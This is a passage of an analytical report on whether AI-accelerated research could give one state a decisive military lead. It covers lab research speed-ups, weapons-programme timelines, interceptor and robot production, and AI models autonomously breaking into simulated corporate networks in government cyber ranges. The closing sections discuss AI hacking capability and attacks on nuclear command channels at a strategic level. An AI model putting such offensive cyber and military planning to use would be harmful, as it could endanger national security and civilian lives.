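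Training time sets another limit. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, according to a comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. In the table above, the fifth doubling at r = 2 takes three months. From then on, a laboratory would have to find its gains in shorter runs or in changes to models it had already trained. Eth and Davidson think this would slow an explosion but not necessarily prevent one, because efficiency gains can also shorten training runs.

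METR staff, the best-informed outsiders to look for such limits, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted their analysis of the possible bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Readers outside the company therefore can't check whether the finding rests on a measurement of experiments or on the opinions of the people running them.

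### OpenAI's loss figures

A laboratory first trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative logarithm of this probability, and the model's overall loss is the average over all the tokens in a test text.

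OpenAI published its own series in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, proposes the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At these losses, GPT-3.5 gave the typical correct token a probability of 37 percent, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for the mathematical model.

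Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 base models in the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. At the old rate, getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years.

An explosion would produce a bend like that near its beginning, but so would a company fixing a long-standing problem. In a comment, gw argues for the second explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have made several quick jumps by using computing power that it previously couldn't use well. On this account, ordinary human research explains most of the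 drop.

The timing fits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3. Toby Ord, whose work on intelligence explosions appeared in the first section, worries that the curve's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits that its test set, taken from its own code, is small. Raschka would also like to see loss plotted against training compute. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop came from better ideas and how much from bigger training runs.

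Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. After pretraining, laboratories use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to reason and carry out tasks. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and stressed that loss doesn't depend on this stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

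The trend in broader measures of capability hasn't changed in 2026 the way the trend in loss has. METR staff suggested in December that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone confirms or refutes that hypothesis, it would be a mistake to put the sevenfold figure, which measures how well OpenAI's base models predict code, into the formula for R.

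### How much faster are the laboratories working?

METR's study of Anthropic is more direct evidence, because METR looked at whether AI is speeding up the research itself. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

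That was more than many forecasters had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

The estimate is fragile, though. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while a private version called it plausible that the company had passed that level. Brinsa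 (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Bigger training runs already provide part of the progress, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. If experiments matter as much as labour, that improvement requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra's best guess rises to about ten times after several months of faster progress, because the easy ideas have been used up by then. Anthropic employees informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

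It is encouraging that the figures of ten and twelve are so close, but Cotra's ten assumes that experiments hold research back, and the twelve relies on people's judgements of their own productivity. If both are roughly right, ten times as much labour has produced twice as much progress. This is evidence for the computing bottleneck as well as for fast automation, and it suggests that R would shrink much less than one would expect from the number of AI researchers.

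Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may also explain the doubling. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index, which combines many tests of AI, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI systems were doing little AI research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that three of four measures sped up and that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models.

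The blogger nostalgebraist connects this with METR's result in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing comment thread. The 2024 speed-up was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but did so by about the same factor in late 2025. Each company therefore seems to have doubled its pace once, and Anthropic may simply have got its gains from reinforcement learning later. If AI assistance had caused another doubling on top of the first, the fastest laboratory would now be improving four times as fast as the original trend. METR has seen evidence that outsiders haven't, so it may have good reasons to reject the reinforcement-learning explanation, but the public scores fit it well.

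The two explanations predict different things for 2027. A new training method would raise the pace once, after which scores would rise along a steeper straight line, whereas under a self-sustaining acceleration the pace would keep increasing. In the table for r = 2, the pace doubles over the first two doublings and doubles again over the next two. Cotra writes that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. So far the pace has doubled only once, which is too little data to fit a curve.

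### Mathematics and judgement

In 2026, AI systems also solved a wave of long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki writes that a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. The mathematical results show that AI can have original ideas that experts had missed. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a finished proof and a mathematician doesn't need thousands of chips to test an idea. The results are therefore strong evidence about the labour in Cotra's formula, but almost none about the experiments.

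AI research also requires judgement about which questions are worth asking. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's tests to include more tasks that need this judgement. One new task was to design an evaluation that METR's researchers would want to use, but they found none of the AI designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they continued to improve exponentially on tasks with checkable answers.

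Eth and Davidson's formula applies only once AI can do the whole job of AI research. Until then, people have to do the parts that AI can't, and those parts come to take up most of the time. Even if AI did 90 percent of the work instantly, research would go only ten times as fast if people did the remaining 10 percent at their old speed. Weapons research would face the same limit wherever choosing a good question is harder than answering it.

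### Could a lead grow or shrink?

Even a very fast explosion gives a state an advantage only if its rival doesn't have one a few weeks later. The United States currently has an estimated lead of about seven months over China (see the previous section), and whether that is a big lead depends on r.

Suppose the rival follows the same path as the leader, seven months behind, and the first doubling takes twelve months. When the leader finishes that doubling, its software is 1.5 times as efficient as the rival's. In an explosion where r is 2, that ratio grows to almost four after the leader's fifth doubling and about fourteen after its eighth, although the rival is still seven months behind. In a fizzle where r is 0.5, the ratio shrinks to 1.2 after the second doubling and 1.1 after the third, leaving the leader with almost no advantage.

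Leaks and imitation can shorten the gap. If the rival could copy each advance within three months, the leader in the r = 2 example would be only twice as far along as the rival after the leader's fifth doubling, instead of almost four times as far. Laboratories think their methods are worth copying. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and Pachocki concedes that publishing OpenAI's loss figures helps competitors see where the company stands.

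Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that if a leader slows down for safety but its researchers keep discovering methods it has agreed not to use yet, those methods can leak or be stolen. The rival might then use them before the leader does.

A good method can also make up for a shortage of chips. In September 2026, the American start-up Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese system, using about a fiftieth of the computing power. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) puts the cost at about half a million dollars. If a small company can do this, so could a state with limited access to advanced chips, provided it discovered or stole the method. But while the method stays secret, it widens the lead of whoever has it.

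Anyone can download and run open-weight models, which limits how far behind a rival can fall. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that the best of them gain 13.3 points a year on Epoch's index, while the best models of any kind gain 16.6. If both trends continued, the open models would fall another 2.4 months behind each year. This is a rough guide to the national gap because Chinese companies make some of the leading open models, although they may also have better models that they keep private. At 2.4 months a year, a seven-month lead would grow to 12 months in about two years and to 24 months in about seven. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead would be decisive within a range that starts at 12 months.

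Those straight-line trends would not hold in an explosion or after a theft. But even a rival that stole the leader's best model and methods would have to run them on its own chips. Suppose the rival has half as many chips as the leader, both start on the same day with identical software, and the leader's first doubling takes twelve months. The rival has half as many AI researchers, so each of its doublings takes twice as long. With r = 0.5, the leader's software is never more than twice as good as the rival's, but with r = 2, it is about eleven times as good by the leader's fifth doubling. In an explosion, having half the chips would hurt the rival more than starting seven months late.

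## How long does it take to turn research into fielded weapons?

A state with an idea for a weapon still has to design and test the weapon (D), then build it in quantity and deploy it (B). In the first section's invented example, these two steps took 42 of the leader's 54 months. AI should shorten them most where people are thinking and writing, and least where they are waiting for concrete to set or for a rocket to reach the launch pad.

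### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The rest takes as long as before, and soon accounts for most of the running time. The same arithmetic applies to any process in which only some of the steps get faster. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast, then

new time = old time × (1 − p + p/s)

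Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, with six years of design and paperwork and four years of tests, construction and crew training. If AI does the design and paperwork ten times as fast, they take 0.6 years instead of six, and the programme takes 4.6 years, a saving of 5.4 years. Speeding up that work further could save at most another seven months or so, because the other four years would remain.

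The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. If engineers write the software while builders dig the silos, finishing the software early saves no time unless the rest of the project is waiting for it. But a better design can be easier to build. A missile with half as many parts needs fewer suppliers and inspections, so AI used only for design could still take some time off the other four years.

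### How long programmes take now

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapons every year. In its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), GAO puts the average time to deliver a capability at over 12 years and expects it to rise. If design and paperwork took 60 percent of that time, as in the invented programme, completing them instantly would still leave almost five years.

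The Pentagon also has a faster route, which is supposed to take five years. Of the 40 programmes that took it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with technologies that weren't ready, which delayed them. If AI had finished developing those technologies before the programmes began, it would have shortened D as well as R.

Sentinel, the missile that will replace America's 50-year-old Minuteman III, has been delayed by both slow design and the amount of construction it requires. The programme started in September 2016 and entered development four years later. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) reports that the first flight has slipped by about four years, to March 2028. That flight will be the first from a silo, but the Air Force plans an earlier launch from a pad in 2027, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).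 The missile should enter service in the early 2030s instead of 2029, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027*.

AI ought to fix some of the program's problems, which include late software, trouble with the design tools, and unfinished designs for the launch facilities. But the Air Force also has to replace more than 600 facilities across five states, and even perfect software from the start would not have done that construction. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Delivering deterrence* explains that the Air Force decided to dig new silos because refitting 450 old ones, each a little different, would bring unpredictable costs and safety hazards.

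### The fastest programmes on record

The Manhattan Project took about three years, from the summer of 1942, when the US Army took charge, to the first nuclear test in July 1945. Polaris, the first American ballistic missile that submarines could fire from underwater, took just under four years, from December 1956 to the first patrol in November 1960. Even without AI, both were three or four times as fast as today's average programme.

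| Programme | Start | First usable result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Summer 1942 | Bombs, summer 1945 | About 3 years |
| Polaris | December 1956 | One submarine on patrol, November 1960 | Just under 4 years |
| Sentinel | September 2016 | In service, early 2030s (planned) | At least 14 years |

Both older programmes had priority for money, people and materials, and both began later steps before finishing earlier ones. The Manhattan Project built several kinds of plant for making bomb material at the same time, because nobody knew which would work. The Navy took an attack submarine that a shipyard had already begun, cut the hull in two and added a section for 16 missiles, rather than wait for a submarine designed for the purpose. It also accepted a first missile with a range of about 1,200 nautical miles, although it had wanted 1,500.

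A government can do all this today if it is frightened enough, so AI would add less than it seems to. A crash programme removes much of the paperwork and waiting that AI would otherwise speed up, so the two savings overlap. Most of the remaining work is building. More than 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories and on producing uranium and plutonium. By May 1945 the uranium bomb lacked only its uranium, so designing it faster would not have made it ready sooner. A leader with superb AI might cut a twelve-year programme to three or four years, but cutting it to one would also require building the factories faster.

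These programmes also produced very little at first. The United States had exploded three nuclear devices by the end of the war, and the Navy didn't commission the last of its 41 Polaris submarines until 1967. A disarming strike needs nearly all of its sensors and interceptors working on the same day, so 1967, when the fleet was complete, is a better comparison than 1960.

### Can simulation replace testing?

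Engineers already test designs on computers before they build anything, and AI would let them test far more. The most ambitious tool is a digital twin, a virtual copy of a weapon that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. GAO found that few major programmes had a digital twin that met its standards, and few were testing a complete digital prototype in a simulated operating environment. Programmes could therefore improve a lot even before AI gets better.

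A simulation depends on measurements of the real thing. The Army plans to link all the data from physical tests of its XM30 fighting vehicle to the vehicle's digital twin, which GAO considers good practice. The United States hasn't exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. It checks its warheads with laboratory experiments and simulations, and it can compare the simulations with more than 1,000 earlier tests. Nobody has a comparable record for an ocean-wide system of submarine sensors. Its designers would need to know what traces a slow, deep submarine leaves in different seas and seasons, and they would have to practise on their own country's submarines because a rival wouldn't provide one.

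Reliability is especially hard to simulate, since the worst failures are often ones nobody thought to model. To be 95 percent confident that an interceptor works at least 99 percent of the time, the leader would need about 300 test shots in a row without a failure, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 5 percent. For 99.9 percent reliability, it would need about 3,000.

If interceptors were cheap, the leader could afford 3,000 shots and might fire them all within a few weeks. But when a shot reveals a flaw, engineers have to fix it, build a new batch and test again, so the number of rounds matters more than the number of shots. If a design needs eight rounds of four months each, testing takes 32 months. If simulation catches enough mistakes beforehand to cut eight rounds to three, testing takes 12 months. Even the best simulation would not make D as short as the AI's thinking time.

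Governments can partly choose how much to test a weapon before using it. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full test because its physicists trusted the simple design, but they insisted on testing the more complicated plutonium bomb. A missile shield is closer to the plutonium bomb in complexity, and a government that relied on one would be risking its own cities if it failed.

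### What the buildup would cost

Pimpale's estimate of two to five years for a disarming capability starts from how aerospace companies spend their money. According to Pimpale, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which launch small satellites and publish their accounts, spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 percent on administration such as contracts and compliance. Most of the spending in these two categories pays for people who think and write for a living. The other 31 to 51 percent is the direct cost of building and launching rockets, which includes technicians' and engineers' labour and bought-in parts.

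If AI made research and administration free, the companies would still have to pay that 31 to 51 percent in direct costs, so their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. This is Amdahl's law applied to money. Pimpale predicts a fall of about tenfold, which would require direct costs to fall too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers engineering and qualification testing, which manufacturers have to spread over few sales. If engineering also became nearly free for every supplier, and orders grew, a tenfold fall looks possible. But AI helps less with qualification testing, because it involves shaking, heating and freezing real hardware.

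AI would also avoid a staffing delay. One programme office told GAO that it takes eight months to a year to hire someone from outside government, get them a security clearance and teach them enough to be useful. Pimpale points out that a government would have to clear an AI only once and could then run as many copies as it liked.

The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors that can defend the whole country, each with a 55 percent chance of stopping a warhead. Firing four at each warhead would raise that to about 96 percent if the shots were independent, but the 44 interceptors would then be enough for only 11 warheads, and a single submarine could carry 200 warheads. Pimpale expects the price of an interceptor to fall by a factor of about 23, from about $70 million to about $3 million. But each one also sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials,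 so the combined cost would fall by less than a factor of four, from about $91 million to about $24 million. Pimpale would therefore put several interceptors at each site.

The largest part of the plan is in space. Interceptors in orbit would hit missiles soon after launch, before they release their warheads. Because the interceptors circle the Earth, only a few are in reach of any one place at any one moment. On Pimpale's figures, it takes about 10,000 in orbit to be sure of stopping one missile from anywhere, and 100,000 to stop ten missiles from the same place. A submarine can fire about one a minute. Missile submarines typically have 12 to 20 launch tubes, so even 100,000 interceptors could leave several missiles from a single submarine for the ground-based defences to stop. (Pimpale's later article speaks of "tens of thousands", which would stop fewer still.)

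Pimpale estimates that the 100,000 interceptors would cost about $20 billion. Half is for the interceptors themselves, at $100,000 each, and half is for launching them, at one tonne each and $100 a kilogram. Both prices are guesses about the future. Launches currently cost about $1,600 a kilogram, and a 1988 estimate for a similar system, Brilliant Pebbles, works out at $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor in today's money. At the current launch price and the Brilliant Pebbles estimate, the total would be $250 billion to $310 billion.

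That is still less than half of what the United States spends on defence in a year. The 1988 figure was for a system that nobody built, so it may well be too low. Even at twice that cost, a superpower that wanted the shield badly enough could pay for it over several years without help from AI. Pimpale may therefore be putting too much weight on money, since a state with a large budget can still be short of factories and rockets.

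### Could anyone build and launch that many?

SpaceX's Starlink is the closest existing example of satellite mass production. Pimpale notes that it has about 10,000 satellites in orbit, roughly as many as the original plan for Brilliant Pebbles called for. SpaceX began launching them in quantity in 2019 and launched roughly 3,000 in 2025. At that rate, launching 100,000 interceptors would take about 33 years. To finish in three years, the leader would have to build and launch about 33,000 a year, eleven times SpaceX's 2025 rate. If interceptors lasted about five years in orbit, as Starlink satellites do, it would then have to replace about 20,000 a year to maintain the shield.

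Existing missile-defence factories are much further from that rate. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the Patriot system's main interceptors in 2025. These interceptors are smaller, never go into orbit and come from a mature production line that the US government badly wants to expand.

Launching is just as hard. The 100,000 interceptors would weigh about 100,000 tonnes. SpaceX's Falcon 9 carries about 17 tonnes of satellites at a time, so launching them all would take about 5,900 flights. SpaceX made about 165 in 2025, and at that pace the job would take 36 years. Pimpale bases the launch price on Starship, a much larger rocket that SpaceX designed to carry about 100 tonnes and fly again quickly. Starship would need 1,000 flights, or nearly one a day for three years. The buildup therefore depends at least as much on Starship, an ordinary commercial engineering project, as on AI.

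Pimpale gives times for the separate parts:

- one to two years for new satellites to start coming into service
- two to four years for a system that can find submarines
- three to five years for missile defence
- five to seven years for new submarines, even if AI does almost all the design work

The leader can work on the satellites and interceptors at the same time, so the plan takes as long as its slowest essential part. Pimpale thinks the plan is viable only with missile defence, because some of the rival's missiles will always survive. If so, the total should be three to five years, and it's unclear why the estimate of "two to five" starts at two.

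Pimpale thinks the largest technical uncertainty is whether AI can help a factory make thousands of copies of a working prototype. Much of the knowledge in a good factory exists only in its workers' heads and habits, so an AI has little written material to learn from. GAO describes a recent case in which production of the US Army's hypersonic missiles (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound) was held up because the standards for work on the line were missing, inconsistent or unclear. This delayed the Army's second battery by at least six months, and two Navy programmes that depended on the same line also had trouble. An AI could presumably have written clearer standards, but only after somebody found out what the workers should be doing.

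### Factories that build factories

Production would grow faster if AI-run factories and robots could build more factories and robots, a process known as an industrial explosion. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) divides it into three stages. In the first, people do the physical work while AI watches through cameras and microphones and tells each worker what to do. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. In the third, very small machines build copies of themselves, perhaps doubling in number in days or weeks, as fruit flies do.

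The first stage could matter most to a government in a hurry because it needs no new robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office staff moving into manual jobs, then round down. That looks optimistic for weapons, because the threefold gain is the gap between top and average firms, and part of that gap probably comes from better machines, which advice can't supply. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

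For the second stage, they expect the number of robots to double in about a year at first. Each year, US manufacturing produces goods worth about half as much as its own buildings and machines, so if it made only more buildings and machines, it would double in size in about two years. Working day and night under better management might halve that time.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure with far more detail. US government tables record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, such as electricity and ore for aluminium smelting, and what buildings and equipment each industry owns. Binder uses them to calculate how fast the whole system could copy itself if robots did all the work and owners reinvested everything. With 2017 production methods, output would double roughly every year, or every 20 months if owners reinvested only half.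 *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from Binder's longer series, allows production methods to change and gets a doubling time of four to eight months.

A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, or 3.3 years at one doubling a year. Better robots would shorten that time. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If the growth rate doubled each time the number of robots did, successive doublings would take 12, 6 and 3 months, and a tenfold increase would take about 1.8 years. If the number of robots had to double three or more times before the growth rate doubled, a tenfold increase would still take over three years.

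But annual doubling wouldn't begin immediately, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates that if owners reinvest half of all output and new factories take half a year to come into use, energy production would take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Machinery and metals would grow much sooner because they start from a low base, doubling within months in the version without construction delays. A weapons programme needs machinery more than it needs extra power stations, so it might not have to wait the full four years.

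A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* thinks advanced computer chips could delay everything, since chip factories are extremely complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the equipment to matter much, but hadn't investigated the question in detail. The objection seems stronger for weapons than for the economy as a whole, because interceptors need specialised chips and optics, and the AI that designs them needs the most advanced chips.

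The largest assumption is that AI can already do essentially all human work, including physical work through robots. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems weren't close to that. Pimpale's scenario doesn't include AI that capable either, so annual doubling can't make its timetable feasible unless AI becomes much more capable than Pimpale assumes.

### How quickly could robots arrive?

A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working day and night. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses figures like this to suggest that the number of robots could double in months. But a short payback time only shows that people would want to buy robots, not how quickly manufacturers could make them.

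In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most of the robots were for research and marketing.

The scarcest components are reducers, the gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints. Manufacturers make about 3 million a year of one important type, and each humanoid needs six, so the current supply is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made now. Reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise production between ten and thirty times by 2030.

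Building factories adds a delay that money can't entirely remove. A new factory takes six to nine months in China when builders push for speed, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. To make 10 million humanoid robots a year, the world would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

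Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Building capacity would take up much of the first year. They assume that people run everything and that robots don't yet help to build robots, so a superintelligent manager might do better, though it would still have to start with the factories that exist in 2027.

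### What wartime production shows

Denain and Rivière also collected cases in which a war forced factories to expand. The table shows how long output would take to rise tenfold at the annual growth rate in each case. The last column applies the same rates to Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors, on the generous assumption that the leader can make and launch 3,000 a year from the first day, as SpaceX does with Starlink satellites.

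| Growth like that of | Output multiplies each year by | Years to tenfold output | Years to make 100,000 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tanks, Second World War | 4.47 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Binder's automated economy | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.91 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.7 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
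| No growth | 1.0 | Never | 33 |

In the 1940s, American factories expanded the output of tanks and fighters faster than Binder's robots would expand the economy. They did it by converting existing industry, such as car plants that could switch to military vehicles. The same approach might work for interceptors. All 100,000 would weigh about 100,000 tonnes in total, while American factories make roughly 10 million cars and trucks a year, weighing well over 10 million tonnes. The leader would need to convert a small part of its existing industry to make rocket motors and sensors, and staff it with people or machines that could do the work, but it wouldn't need a bigger economy or an industrial explosion.

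Products without an existing industry can take years to scale up, as synthetic rubber did. American output grew more than fourfold a year during the war, but it started from almost nothing, and the industry still took four years to build. Orbital interceptors fall somewhere between tanks and rubber, because the satellite factories exist but nobody has ever mass-produced the interceptors.

### Adding up D and B

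For a disarming capability that depends on large numbers of satellites and interceptors, one to two years seems a reasonable guess for D. That matches the time Pimpale gives for new satellites and allows three or four rounds of testing. B would then take two and a half to five and a half years at the growth rates in the table, plus at least six months to set up the first production lines. Done in sequence, the two steps would take four to eight years. A leader could save perhaps a year by starting to build before it had finished testing, as the Manhattan Project did, but it would risk launching large numbers of interceptors that don't work.

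So Pimpale's five years is plausible for a state making an enormous effort, but two years isn't. China would have an advantage in building factories, and the United States in launching satellites. Superintelligence could improve on these figures if it found a much simpler method, and a capability that needed almost no construction would avoid most of B.

In the first section's example, the rival needed 42 months to notice, choose a response and field it. Even at the low end of this estimate, D and B take the leader 48 months, not counting research or authorisation. The rival would lose that contest only if it were slower than in the example, perhaps because it missed the launch of several thousand satellites or misunderstood their purpose.

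## Could a decisive capability need almost no construction?

A leader that wants 100,000 interceptors in orbit has to build them, but it already owns nuclear missiles, attack submarines, satellites and a great deal of computing power. If all it lacks is a way into the rival's networks, or better analysis of the intelligence it collects, it needs only new software. Software takes almost no time to copy, so building and deployment (B) would shrink from years to perhaps weeks. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive depends on a case like this.

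The leader could hack the networks that carry the rival's warnings and orders, or find the rival's forces in data from existing sensors.

### How well AI can attack a company's network

The best public evidence about AI hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests leading models. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest range so far, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research.

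AISI built the Zero Energy cyber range with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI had left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one. Each model started with a computer connected to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research section.

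| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

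AI models got better at attacking computer networks very quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on a much harder network. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, never succeeded on that network.

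Four months is shorter than the estimated American lead over China of about seven months. One state could therefore have a hacking ability that its rival's best model completely lacks, as the "mere months" claim requires.

### The conditions of the test

Zero Energy had automated protection, but nobody was watching the network or responding to intruders. A military network would have people doing both. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, suggests that these people would make a big difference, because AI has improved much more at breaking in than at staying hidden. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 percent on evading detection, up from 51 percent.

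The models also started from a better position than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services immediately, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation.

The models were also held back by a lack of human guidance and by budgets that were tiny by a government's standards. At $168 a run, a state could pay for a million runs with $168 million. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

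Twelve successes out of twelve also leave some doubt about reliability. If the true success rate were 78 percent, twelve straight successes would still happen about one time in twenty. A 78 percent chance of a break-in would alarm a company, but an attacker who needed ten such break-ins to work at once would succeed only about 8 percent of the time, assuming the attempts were independent.

The testers' findings on hardened targets also seem to conflict, but they can both be right, because "hardened" covers everything from a careful company to a nuclear command bunker. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. One way to meet OpenAI's definition of that level is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Irregular, however, found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against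 fully hardened targets".

### Why nuclear command is harder to attack

In Zero Energy, the models needed to find only one way in, whereas an attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation has to block every channel that could carry a launch order, because one order reaching one submarine could be enough. If there were ten independent channels, for example, and the attacker had a 90 percent chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all ten would be 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35 percent.

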